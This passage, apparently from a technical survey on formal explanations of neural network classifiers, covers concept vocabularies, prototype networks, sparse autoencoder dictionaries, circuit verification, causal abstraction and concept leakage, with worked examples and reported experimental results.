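Canizales and colleagues built the vocabulary from about 13,000 frequent words in image captions. They removed function words, near-duplicates and words too similar to the class names, which left 1,500. From these, they kept the words with the strongest average presence in the data, with 150 for CLIP, 200 for VGG19 and 300 for ResNet18. Even 150 concepts have about 10^45 subsets, too many to search exhaustively, so they use three algorithms that find only some of the explanations.

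*NaiveEnum* tests every set of at most two concepts, which is 45,151 sets for a vocabulary of 300. *XpEnum* uses the hitting set duality between sufficient and contrastive sets. In each round, it finds a minimal set that hits every contrastive set found so far and tests whether that set is sufficient. If so, the algorithm shrinks it by deleting concepts. Otherwise, the concepts outside the set form a contrastive set, which the algorithm shrinks and adds to the list. It stops after 250 rounds. *XpSatEnum* takes the explanations that XpEnum found for individual images and tests each one on the other images in the group.

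The experiments covered CLIP and versions of ResNet18 and VGG19 for two data sets. RIVAL10 has photographs of animals and objects in ten classes, and EuroSAT has satellite images in ten land-use classes. Each group consisted of up to 700 images that a network had classified the same way, such as correctly classified cats or deer misclassified as cars. With Ortho or SPLiCE, XpEnum needed five to ten minutes for 700 images, or less than a second per image. NaiveEnum took about two hours, and XpSatEnum often took several. LEACE, which has to compute a new transformation for each combination of erased concepts, produced no sufficient sets within the limits on time and set size.

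A single image can have hundreds of explanations. For correctly classified cars in ResNet18, XpEnum with Ortho found an average of 42.5 sufficient sets per image, and XpSatEnum found 547.7. But in each of the four groups in the main evaluation, with at least one erasure method, five or fewer explanations together accounted for every image. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones did.

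Some of the explanations are useful for finding faults. Erasing any one of "traffic", "parking", "van" or "bus" changed the class of every deer image that VGG19 had misclassified as a car. Other explanations are puzzling, such as "milk", the most common one for VGG19's correctly classified cats, and "fairy" and "coal", which were among the top ones for CLIP's images of annual crops. Such words may reveal a spurious correlation in the classifier, or they may come from the method. Canizales and colleagues suspect that the poor linear map accounts for some of VGG19's results.

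The results are also specific to each photograph. If {harbour} is sufficient for a photograph of a ship, the class remains "ship" when the method erases the other concepts from that photograph's embedding. The network may still classify other photographs with a harbour differently. CLIP's embeddings have 512 dimensions, and 150 concept vectors span at most 150 of them, so Ortho leaves at least 362 dimensions untouched even when it erases the whole vocabulary. "Harbour" is sufficient only in combination with whatever those dimensions contain, which varies between photographs.

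For a true concept bottleneck, sufficiency over all vectors covers every input because each input produces one of those vectors. The erased versions of one embedding do not include the embeddings of other images, so that proof does not carry over. The recurrence of an explanation across hundreds of images is only statistical evidence that it is general.

### Similarity to prototypes

Prototype networks allow a guarantee that does cover other images. Their encoder turns an image into a grid of parts, each a list of numbers. The network compares every part with a set of prototypes, which are parts of training images it has learned as typical of a class. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity to any part, called the prototype's activation. A linear head then computes the class scores from the activations. The standard explanation lists the prototypes with the highest activations,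 usually ten.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* uses two species of penguin to show why such a list may be insufficient. The network learns the prototypes without names, so their names are only for the reader.

| Prototype | Weight: emperor | Weight: royal | Activation, image A | Activation, image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
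| black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score: emperor / royal** | | | **47 / 115** | **137 / 115** |

The royal beak has the highest activation, 8, in both images. The network classifies image A as a royal penguin and image B as an emperor, so the royal beak alone does not explain the decision on A.

Suppose an explanation states the activations of the top two prototypes, 8 for the royal beak and 3 for the emperor neck patch. All other activations must then lie between 0 and 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor beak and the black back have activation 3 and the royal crests 0, which gives a score of 81 for the emperor and 95 for the royal. The royal penguin's score is higher even in this case, so the two prototypes are sufficient. The neck patch is evidence for the emperor, but it belongs in the explanation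 because its activation limits how high the remaining ones can be.

The paper also defines explanations that fix the similarity between particular parts and prototypes. The triangle inequality then limits the values of the pairs that are not fixed. If a part is at distance 2 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the part is between 3 and 7 from the second. A more elaborate version encloses each part in a sphere that shrinks as the explanation fixes more distances. Both versions give a range for every activation. Because the head is linear, checking a set of pairs takes one worst-case calculation per rival class and no verifier. The algorithm adds pairs until the check succeeds, then tries to delete them one at a time. Both stages take polynomial time, but the sphere version exceeded a two-day limit on some of the larger images.

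The ranges cover every possible image, so any image that meets the stated conditions gets the same class. But they also cover activations that no image produces, which can make the explanations longer. For example, a concept explanation may have to cover feathers without a beak. The table gives average sizes. The pairs come from the triangle method.

| Data | Parts per image | Pairs, correct predictions | Pairs, incorrect predictions | Top prototypes needed, correct predictions |
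|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 16 | 6.2 | none sampled | 8.8 |
| small photographs, 10 classes | 1 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 36.9 |
| small photographs, 100 classes | 1 | 276.7 | 394.3 | 867.6 |
| flowers | 16 | 394.8 | 973.5 | 193.6 |
| cats and dogs | 49 | 748.9 | 18,130 | 67.9 |
| cars | 49 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 | 12.3 |
| birds | 49 | 670.9 | 98,000 | 217.0 |

Ten prototypes are enough on average only for the digits, so most of the standard explanations on the other data sets leave out something that could change the class. For misclassified birds, the explanation contains all 98,000 pairs of part and prototype. The paper suggests that the size of an explanation could serve as a warning that a prediction is wrong. It also concedes that people arguably cannot interpret explanations this long, and attributes the length to the prototype networks rather than to the method. The loose ranges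 may account for part of the length, since the algorithm keeps any pair it cannot prove unnecessary.

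## Learned features and the choice of a small vocabulary

A list of human concepts leaves out whatever its designers did not think of. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a vocabulary from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer. It usually learns tens of thousands of units, which have no names at first, but only a few are active at a time.

### Rewriting an activation as a short sum

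At each layer, a language model represents every token by an activation h of d numbers. A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of M directions in the same space, with M much larger than d. Each direction is an entry of the dictionary (also called a "latent" or "feature"). For the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, for example, d is 2,048 and M is 32,768.

The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder calculates an amount zᵢ for each entry, a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, and then sets most of the amounts to zero. Under one common rule, TopK, only a fixed number of the largest amounts survive. Under another, JumpReLU, an amount survives if it exceeds a threshold learned for that entry. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction dᵢ by its amount and adds up the results:

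ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M,

where b is a constant vector. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping the number of nonzero amounts small.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can describe the activation (3.08, 3.94) with one active entry, as 5 times the third direction. This gives (3, 4), with a small error of (0.08, −0.06). Using the first two directions instead would remove the error but take two active entries.

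To name an entry, researchers typically collect passages that activate it strongly and ask a language model what the passages have in common. The entries can then serve as a vocabulary for explanations, and the rest of the network can be treated as the head that computes the decision from them.

### Three different counts

The number of entries can mean the size of the dictionary, the number active at one token, or the number active anywhere in a text. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) presents dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 language models. The accompanying post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, recommends, for most purposes, a dictionary of about 262,000 entries with 30 to 60 active per token. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) releases dictionaries for seven Qwen models. The last column of the table gives the number of subsets, treating the dictionary sizes as powers of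 two.

| What is counted | Release | Entries | Subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| dictionary | Gemma Scope 2, smallest | 16,384 | 10^4,932 |
| dictionary | Gemma Scope 2, recommended | 262,144 | 10^78,913 |
| dictionary | Gemma Scope 2, largest | 1,048,576 | 10^315,653 |
| dictionary | Qwen-Scope | 32,768 to 131,072 | 10^9,864 to 10^39,457 |
| active at one token | Gemma Scope 2, full range | 10 to 150 | 10^3 to 10^45 |
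| active at one token | Gemma Scope 2, recommended | 30 to 60 | 10^9 to 10^18 |
| active at one token | Qwen-Scope | 50 or 100 | 10^15 or 10^30 |
| active in a 200-token text | 50 per token | 50 to 10,000 | 10^15 to 10^3,010 |

The figures in the last row are calculated rather than measured. The lower one assumes that every token activates the same 50 entries, and the upper one assumes that no two tokens share an entry. Even if the 10,000 activations involve only 1,000 distinct entries, there are about 10^301 subsets.

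These figures are for a single layer. Qwen-Scope has a separate dictionary for each layer, so one token in its 64-layer model has at least 3,200 active entries in total.

Only the number of dictionary entries active at one token can be small enough for an exhaustive search over subsets. At a thousand evaluations per second, the search takes about a second for ten active entries, 12 days for thirty, and about 36,000 years for fifty. The older Gemma Scope dictionaries that researchers most often use average close to 100 active entries per token, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

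### Searching only the active entries

Suppose a token has *a* active entries. A search over these entries sets the amounts in each possible combination to zero, runs the rest of the network each time, and applies the table algorithm for yes/no features. This takes 2^*a* evaluations regardless of the dictionary's size, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in *a*.

But it is a weaker problem than finding a sufficient set. Setting an entry to zero is a fixed replacement, like painting an image block grey. The inactive entries stay at zero throughout, so the search doesn't cover cases where one of them becomes active.

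An example with two entries shows the difference. One entry is active when a film review contains praise, and the other when it contains a negation. The network labels a review "positive" if the praise entry is active and the negation entry is not. The review to explain is "a wonderful film".

| Praise | Negation | Label | Does the search test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | positive | yes |
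| inactive | inactive | not positive | yes |
| active | active | not positive | no |
| inactive | active | not positive | no |

Praise is the only active entry. Removing it changes the label and keeping it preserves the label, so the search returns {praise} as the minimum explanation. But "hardly a wonderful film" activates both entries, and its label is "not positive". The only sufficient set for the original input therefore contains both entries, with praise present and negation absent. A search restricted to active entries cannot find this explanation, because it never includes an absent feature. We cannot dismiss the third row as an unattainable vector, since an ordinary sentence produces it.

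Allowing inactive entries to become active makes the problem large again. There are about 4 × 10^35 ways to choose ten active entries from 16,384, compared with the 1,024 combinations the search tests. A compromise is to switch on one inactive entry at a time, at some typical strength. With ten active entries, this takes about 17 million evaluations, or just under five hours at a thousand per second. It would find the negation in the example but miss any change of label that requires two new entries. Testing all pairs as well would take more than four years.

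### What the dictionary leaves out

The sum ĥ only approximates the activation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of autoencoder on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The autoencoders' dictionaries accounted for 83% to 90% of the variance in the activations.

The missing part can change the decision. In the two-number example, suppose the rest of the network returns "yes" when the first number exceeds 3.05. The true activation, (3.08, 3.94), gives "yes", but the sum, (3, 4), gives "no", so even the full set of entries does not reproduce the class.

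One way to avoid this is to add the error back unchanged in every evaluation. The network then returns the original class when no entry is removed, but the explanation depends on an unnamed vector that differs from token to token. If the error is left out, the explanation describes an altered network.

The share of variance left unexplained is also a poor guide to how much the error harms the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues compared dictionaries for three places in a layer: the attention output, the output of the feed-forward sublayer, and the residual stream, which carries the running total from layer to layer. The unexplained variance was roughly the same in all three, but replacing the activations with their reconstructions harmed predictions more in the residual stream.

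Reducing the error takes more active entries. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, raising the number of active entries from 32 to 80 increased the explained variance from 86.2% to 90.2%. Those 48 extra entries multiply the number of subsets to search by 2.8 × 10^14.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

The entries an autoencoder learns depend partly on the random weights it starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Shared entries made up 30% of a 131,000-entry dictionary for the language model Llama 3 8B and 42% of a 32,768-entry dictionary for the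 much smaller Pythia 160M. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared entries had clear meanings, so we cannot discard them as noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 with 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries. They used a looser test that compares only decoder directions and allows several entries to match the same one. By this test, 52% of entries were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs) and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). More training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8%.

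The unstable entries also matter less to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable entries and groups of unstable entries four times as large, because unstable entries are active less often. Removing the stable entries still did more damage to both. Descriptions of unstable entries also mentioned fragments of words more often (39%, compared with 11% for stable entries).

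Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable entries are different descriptions of the same region. The individual directions change between runs, but together they span largely the same space. In a simulation with 100 known directions, the researchers placed 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders reliably recovered the other 80 but divided the plane differently each time. The researchers caution that this mechanism may not account for every unstable entry in a real model.

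The choice of directions affects an explanation even if the space is the same. The activation (3.08, 3.94) needs one entry if the dictionary contains (0.6, 0.8) and two if it contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1). An explanation is therefore minimum only for a particular dictionary, and a second training run may give a minimum explanation of a different size, with different names. Restricting the vocabulary to stable entries would make explanations more reproducible, but in the GPT-2 experiment about 8,500 entries would still remain.

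### Entries that split and combine

The size of the dictionary also affects its entries. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for GPT-2. They inserted single entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others made it worse because they duplicated what was already there, often as narrower versions of a broad entry.

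Larger dictionaries also contain compounds. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours the nine combined entries because it rewards having few active entries. To look for compounds in real dictionaries, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It broke down an entry for Einstein into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany".

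Compounds speed up the search by reducing the number of active entries, a, but they can hide what the decision depends on. If a classifier uses only colour, the six-entry dictionary gives {blue} as the explanation for a blue square. The nine-entry dictionary gives {blue square}, which suggests that the shape matters. Blocks of pixels that combine relevant and irrelevant ones cause the same problem. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

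### Attribution graphs

An explanation can also use entries from several layers and show how they affect one another. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduces a method that graphs these effects for a single prompt. The method replaces the feed-forward sublayers of an 18-layer language model with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a sublayer's output from that sublayer's input instead of reproducing its own input.

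*circuit-tracer*, a software library for this method, builds a graph whose nodes are active transcoder entries, input tokens, possible output tokens, and error nodes. An error node represents the part of a sublayer's output that the transcoder did not predict. Each link shows the direct effect of one node on another. McDougall and colleagues explain that these effects are easy to calculate because the direct connection between two entries is linear when the model's attention patterns are held fixed.

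The graphs are large before pruning. If each of 18 layers has ten active entries per token, a ten-token prompt gives 1,800 entry nodes, plus 180 error nodes, one per layer and token. With 100 active entries instead of ten, it gives 18,000 entry nodes. Pruning ranks the nodes by their influence on the predicted token and keeps the top ones. McDougall and colleagues compared how many nodes different transcoders need to reach a given share of the total influence. Cross-layer transcoders, whose entries can contribute to several later layers, needed fewer than single-layer ones.

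A graph can retain most of the influence on a prediction without preserving the prediction. Suppose the kept nodes contribute 9 points to a token's score and twenty pruned nodes contribute 0.05 points each, for a total of 10. If the next-best token scores 9.5, setting the pruned nodes to zero changes the prediction, although the graph retains 90% of the influence. If an error node has a large influence, the explanation also includes a part that nobody can name. The first *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that transcoders harmed the model's predictions more than autoencoders with the same number of active entries did. McDougall and colleagues reduced the transcoders' error by adding a linear path from input to output.

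### Circuits with guarantees

A verifier can certify that a set of internal units is sufficient, at least in small networks. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits, which are subnetworks whose output stays close to that of the whole network. They use neurons as the units for handwritten digits and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the other data sets. They do not certify anything about the entries of a learned dictionary.

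It does, however, test the weakness of setting removed units to zero. Under one of its guarantees, patching robustness, the units outside the circuit may take any activations that a specified region of inputs can produce, so an inactive unit can become active, as the negation entry did in the film review. The table compares circuits found by setting the other units to zero with circuits that a verifier checked at every step.

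| Data | Zero replacement: units kept, share that are robust | Verified: units kept, time |
|---|---|---|
| digits | 20.0, 58% | 17.0, 12 minutes |
| small photographs | 65.1, 46% | 65.6, 90 minutes |
| traffic signs | 32.6, 38% | 34.3, 48 minutes |
| aircraft taxiing | 5.8, 57% | 5.4, 3 minutes |

Between 42% and 62% of the circuits that passed the zero test failed when the other units could vary. The verified circuits were all robust and about the same size, so the guarantee took more time but did not require larger circuits.

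Each check runs the network and a copy of the circuit side by side and uses the verifier to determine whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. Users choose what counts as a unit, so they could in principle insert a dictionary into the network and treat its entries as units. But the verifier would then have to handle tens of thousands of entries and the error term, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

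Finding the smallest circuit is also hard when checking a candidate doesn't require a verifier. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies circuits of at most u neurons that reproduce the network's output on one input when all other neurons are removed. Checking a candidate takes one evaluation, but finding such a circuit is NP-hard. Limiting the number of layers does not make the problem fixed-parameter tractable, unless standard beliefs in complexity theory are wrong. Searching over active entries avoids this hardness only when few entries are active.

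### Building the vocabulary into a language model

Developers can also train a language model with a concept layer from the start, as Guide Labs did with Steerling. If the scores for the next token depend only on m concept values at the current position, there is no error term. A set of concepts that is sufficient over all vectors then determines the next token for every text that matches on those concepts, as in other concept bottleneck models.

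The vocabulary has to cover everything the model needs to predict text, though, so m is unlikely to be small. Even a thousand concepts have about 10^301 subsets. With a linear head, checking one subset is quick, but there are too many to check them all. A designer can reduce m by letting some information bypass the concept layer, but this creates the same problem as the error of a sparse autoencoder. If the bypassed information is held fixed, the guarantee covers fewer texts, and if it can vary, the named concepts may no longer be sufficient.

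### Selecting a few entries from a large pool

Most classification tasks probably depend on only a small part of a large dictionary, so we might select a small vocabulary for a task before explaining any decision. The k-Feature Set problem formalizes this selection. Given a list of examples, each with a class and a yes/no value for every candidate entry, we must decide whether some k entries distinguish the classes, meaning that any two examples with different classes differ in at least one of the k.

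Here is a list of three examples with four candidates.

| Animal | Feathers | Beak | Wings | Lays eggs | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | yes | yes | yes | yes | bird |
| turtle | no | yes | no | yes | not a bird |
| bat | no | no | yes | no | not a bird |

The sparrow differs from the turtle in {feathers, wings} and from the bat in {feathers, beak, lays eggs}. The chosen entries must include at least one from each set, so {feathers} is enough. Without feathers in the pool, the smallest vocabulary has two entries, such as {beak, wings}.

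The problem is thus a Hitting Set problem with one set for each pair of examples from different classes. Conversely, the earlier construction of a data set from a family of sets, used to show that small anchors are hard to find, turns any Hitting Set problem into a k-Feature Set problem. Cotta and Moscato proved in 2003 that k-Feature Set is W[2]-complete with k as the parameter, so it is probably not fixed-parameter tractable. Finding a smallest adequate vocabulary, which comes before the search for explanations, is therefore hard in general.

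Sparse dictionaries make the selection easier. If the number of active entries per example is at most a, two examples differ in at most 2a entries. The faster algorithm for finding anchors also relied on small differences between examples, so it works here and tries at most (2a)^k sequences of choices. For a = 10 and k = 5, that is 3.2 million, whereas a dictionary of 16,384 entries has about 10^19 subsets of size five. The selection is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in a and k together. With a = 50 and k = 10, however, the limit is 10^20 sequences, and a is much larger still if it counts the entries active over a whole text.

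A faster, greedy method repeatedly adds the entry that distinguishes the most remaining pairs. If k entries are enough to distinguish every pair, one of them must distinguish at least 1/k of the remaining pairs, so each step removes at least that share. With 500 examples in each of two classes, there are 250,000 pairs, and for k = 5 the method needs at most 63 steps. It often needs fewer, but a vocabulary of 63 entries would be too large for an exhaustive search for explanations.

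Ranking entries one at a time has no such guarantee. *Qwen-Scope* describes a common way to find entries for a concept by comparing their average activation in texts with and without it. Suppose a classifier returns "yes" when exactly one of two entries is active, and all four combinations are equally common. Each entry is active in half the "yes" examples and half the "no" examples. Both therefore have a difference of zero and rank last, although together they determine the class.

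A vocabulary that distinguishes the listed examples may also fail on new ones. {Feathers} separates the sparrow from the turtle and the bat, but so does any property that only the sparrow happens to have, such as a green background in its photograph. More examples rule out some of these accidental properties, but they cannot rule out an entry that is active exactly when the classifier returns "bird". If the pool contains such an entry, the smallest vocabulary has a single entry.

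## When a small vocabulary explains nothing

A vocabulary that encodes the classifier's own answer needs only a few entries even for many classes, however complicated the classifier is.

### Ten digits for a thousand classes

Suppose an image classifier has 1,000 classes, numbered 0 to 999. Let g run the entire classifier and write the number of the predicted class in binary, which takes ten digits. Each digit is one yes/no concept, and the head h turns the digits back into the class. This label code fits the definition f(x) = h(g(x)). Since h has only 1,024 possible inputs, exhaustive search finds a minimum explanation quickly, regardless of image size.

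The explanation is just the answer in another notation. For 872 of the 1,000 classes, only the full set of ten digits is sufficient, even when only attainable vectors are considered. For the other 128, at least one digit can be dropped because the codes from 1,000 to 1,023 stand for no class. For example, class 999 has the code 1111100111. Any code that starts with five ones and has another one in sixth or seventh place is larger than 999, so the two zeros follow from the other eight digits.

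If a classifier returns K different classes, a vocabulary of yes/no concepts needs at least log₂ K concepts to determine its output. If two inputs from different classes had the same concept vector, h would return the same class for both, so the K classes need at least K different vectors. Since m yes/no concepts have only 2^m possible vectors, m must be at least log₂ K. The label code uses log₂ K concepts, rounded up to a whole number, so no vocabulary can be smaller.

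The bound doesn't depend on the number of raw features or the size of the network. One concept is enough for two classes, and sixteen are enough for a language model that picks one of 50,000 tokens. A language model with a concept layer needs a large vocabulary only if the concepts have to mean something other than the next token. Since m can always be small, any value in a concept explanation has to come from restrictions on g.

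Another version of the code has 1,000 concepts, one per class, such as "the network's answer is sparrow". Over the attainable vectors, every explanation contains only the one concept that is true. Picking one concept out of 1,000 takes about as much information as writing ten binary digits, so the explanation is shorter only because the vocabulary is larger.

A developer could also call the ten digits "feathers", "beak" and so on. The definition of a two-part classifier does not mention names, so the guarantee that images with the same values get the same class would still hold. But the reader would believe something false about the images.

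### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

A flexible search for concepts inside an existing network can produce something similar to a label code, though few people would build one on purpose. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study such searches in causal abstraction, which describes a network with a small algorithm whose variables correspond to parts of the network's internal state.

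One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has a single yes/no variable, which records whether the person named first is the giver. If so, the answer is the second name; otherwise it is the first. The experimenters test whether a network contains this variable as follows.

1. They run the network on two sentences and record its activations at a middle layer.
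2. A reversible function, the alignment map, converts each set of activations into new coordinates. A few of these coordinates stand for the variable.
3. They copy those few coordinates from the second sentence into the first, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network.
4. They compare the output with the algorithm's answer for the first sentence when its variable has the value from the second.

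If Juana is the giver in the second sentence, the copied coordinates should change the answer for the first from "Juana" to "Kristi". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of test cases in which the network and the algorithm agree after such a swap. The experimenters train the alignment map to maximize this share.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map may be any reversible function, some map fits any algorithm perfectly to any network that meets five assumptions:

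- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the map is so powerful. Since the activations identify the input, the map can reconstruct the sentence and compute the variable from it. After the swap, the map can output activations that lead to the required answer, because such activations exist. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, just as g performs all the computation in the label code. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

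Their experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that do not solve the task. The researchers trained alignment maps for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With random weights, models of every size reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. A perfect score therefore cannot show that a network uses the variable, or even that it can do the task.

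Rival algorithms can also fit the same network without a flexible map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. They tried two algorithms, each with two intermediate variables, and assigned the variables directly to groups of neurons. Both algorithms fit perfectly, with 159 perfect assignments in total.

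The choice between the two algorithms changes the explanation. Suppose A is true and B is false, so the output is true.

| Variables | Output is true when | Values for this input | Minimum explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B", "not both" | both are true | true, true | {"A or B", "not both"} |
| "A without B", "B without A" | either is true | true, false | {"A without B"} |

The two explanations differ in size and content, although the network and the input are the same. Dictionaries from different training runs have the same problem, but here the ambiguity remains even though the network is small enough for the researchers to list every assignment.

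### Linear maps and unfamiliar cases

The usual remedy is to allow only linear alignment maps, which can rotate the coordinates but cannot carry out a complicated computation. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linear maps but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even they may learn part of the task themselves.

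A linear map may also miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite small recurrent networks that store sequences this way, but knew of no such variable in a pretrained large language model.

Requiring g to be linear does not rule out the label code either. In most classifiers, the last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. With two classes, the decision depends only on whether the difference between the two scores is positive, and that difference is also a weighted sum of the coordinates. A linear g applied to this embedding can therefore return the classifier's answer as a concept. The requirement is more restrictive at earlier layers, where the network has not yet computed the answer.

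Sutter and colleagues also tested their maps on unseen sentences. Interchange-intervention accuracy was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. The maps had learned something about those particular names instead of a general way to read the variable. They did generalize to unseen sentences when the names were shared, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem.

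Geiger and colleagues place the theorem in an older philosophical debate, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept a similar conclusion for neural networks. They accept that a network implements an algorithm if some translation of its internal state makes the two match under interventions, because such a translation gives real control over the network. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. A good explanation should help predict what the system will do in untested circumstances.

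Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. The child succeeds with shapes and faces. If the child judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgements, the same method should work with arrows, once the child can tell up from down. Failure with arrows would show that the child's internal state did not stand for "same" in general. They also argue that the states have to be native to how the system works, because an artificial translation gives no reason to expect success on new inputs.

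They also say that the maps in the theorem are complicated and that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them, but this is true of only one of the three algorithms tested on the child's task. That algorithm copies the first picture into a variable, and it scored about 50% even with non-linear maps. With non-linear maps, the other two scored close to perfect at every layer of a trained network.

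By this standard, the label code explains nothing. Its guarantee covers every new image, but nobody can work out the ten digits for a new image without running the classifier. By contrast, a person can predict the value of a concept such as "feathers" by looking at the photograph.

### High accuracy from uninformative concepts

Leakage can turn even a concept with a clear meaning into a partial code for the label. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with four clusters of points in a plane. The concept is true for the two upper clusters and false for the two lower ones. Each half contains one cluster of class A and one of class B, so knowing whether the concept is true does not help to predict the class.

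A concept detector usually outputs a probability between 0 and 1. The next table shows what happens if this probability depends only on a point's height.

| Height of cluster centre | Class | Detector's output | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B | 0.88 | yes |
| 1 | A | 0.73 | yes |
| −1 | B | 0.27 | no |
| −2 | A | 0.12 | no |

The detector is right about the concept in all four cases. But its four outputs all differ, so a head that receives them can distinguish the clusters and learn the class of each. After rounding, the head receives only "yes" or "no", and each answer is equally common in the two classes.

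Lockhart and colleagues measured the effect on this and two other data sets. In the second, the concepts are false for every example. In the third, the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and guessing would be right about half the time. The only concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4", and the data contain no 3s or 4s.

| Data | Accuracy with probabilities | Accuracy with yes/no values |
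|---|---|---|
| four clusters | 85.6% | 49.5% |
| concepts always false | 98.1% | 47.4% |
| odd or even, without 3s and 4s | 67.3% | 50.5% |

High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model uses its concepts as intended. The bound 2^m ≥ K also applies only to yes/no values. A single real-valued concept could store the class number as a decimal fraction, so a small vocabulary of such concepts does not limit how much information passes through it.

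Rounding discards a detector's uncertainty, which can be useful evidence. Lockhart and colleagues built another data set in which class A contains exactly the points for which the concept is impossible to determine. With rounded values, accuracy was 51.9%. They then ran the detector many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each answer, and averaged the results. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, while accuracy on the original four clusters stayed at 49.7%. However, averaging means an exhaustive search has to cover more vectors. With ten runs per concept, each average has eleven possible values, so the seven melanoma concepts have about 19 million possible vectors instead of 128.

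Lockhart and colleagues state that rounding prevents leakage completely. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found leakage with yes/no values too, though weaker. Both claims can be true if the second concerns detectors that make mistakes. A rounded value that always equals the concept's true value carries no other information, but a detector's errors can depend on the class. The label code with borrowed names is the extreme case, because all its values are "yes" or "no" but the one called "feathers" is unrelated to feathers.

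### Concepts chosen at random

A vocabulary can support accurate predictions even if its concepts are random. If each of 1,000 classes is given a random code of thirty yes/no digits, one per concept, the probability that at least two classes share a code is below 0.05%, so the digits almost certainly determine the class. A deliberately designed code needs ten digits, so choosing the concepts at random only triples the size of the vocabulary.

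This still requires g to be able to determine the class. Suppose instead that g assigns each training image the results of fifty coin flips, regardless of what the image shows. Among 50,000 images, the chance that any two receive the same fifty values is about one in a million. The head can therefore memorize the class of every training image, but it does no better than chance on new ones, so testing on new images reveals that the vocabulary carries no information about the class.

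Random weighted sums of the input are harder to recognize as meaningless. Makonnen and colleagues build concept values from such sums in their simulations, and they note that random projections usually preserve the relative distances between examples. If images of the same class lie close together, their random values are probably close too, so a head can classify new images accurately even though the concepts mean nothing. Rounding these real values would remove some information, but much of it would remain with enough random sums.

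### Measuring leakage

Makonnen and colleagues propose to measure leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

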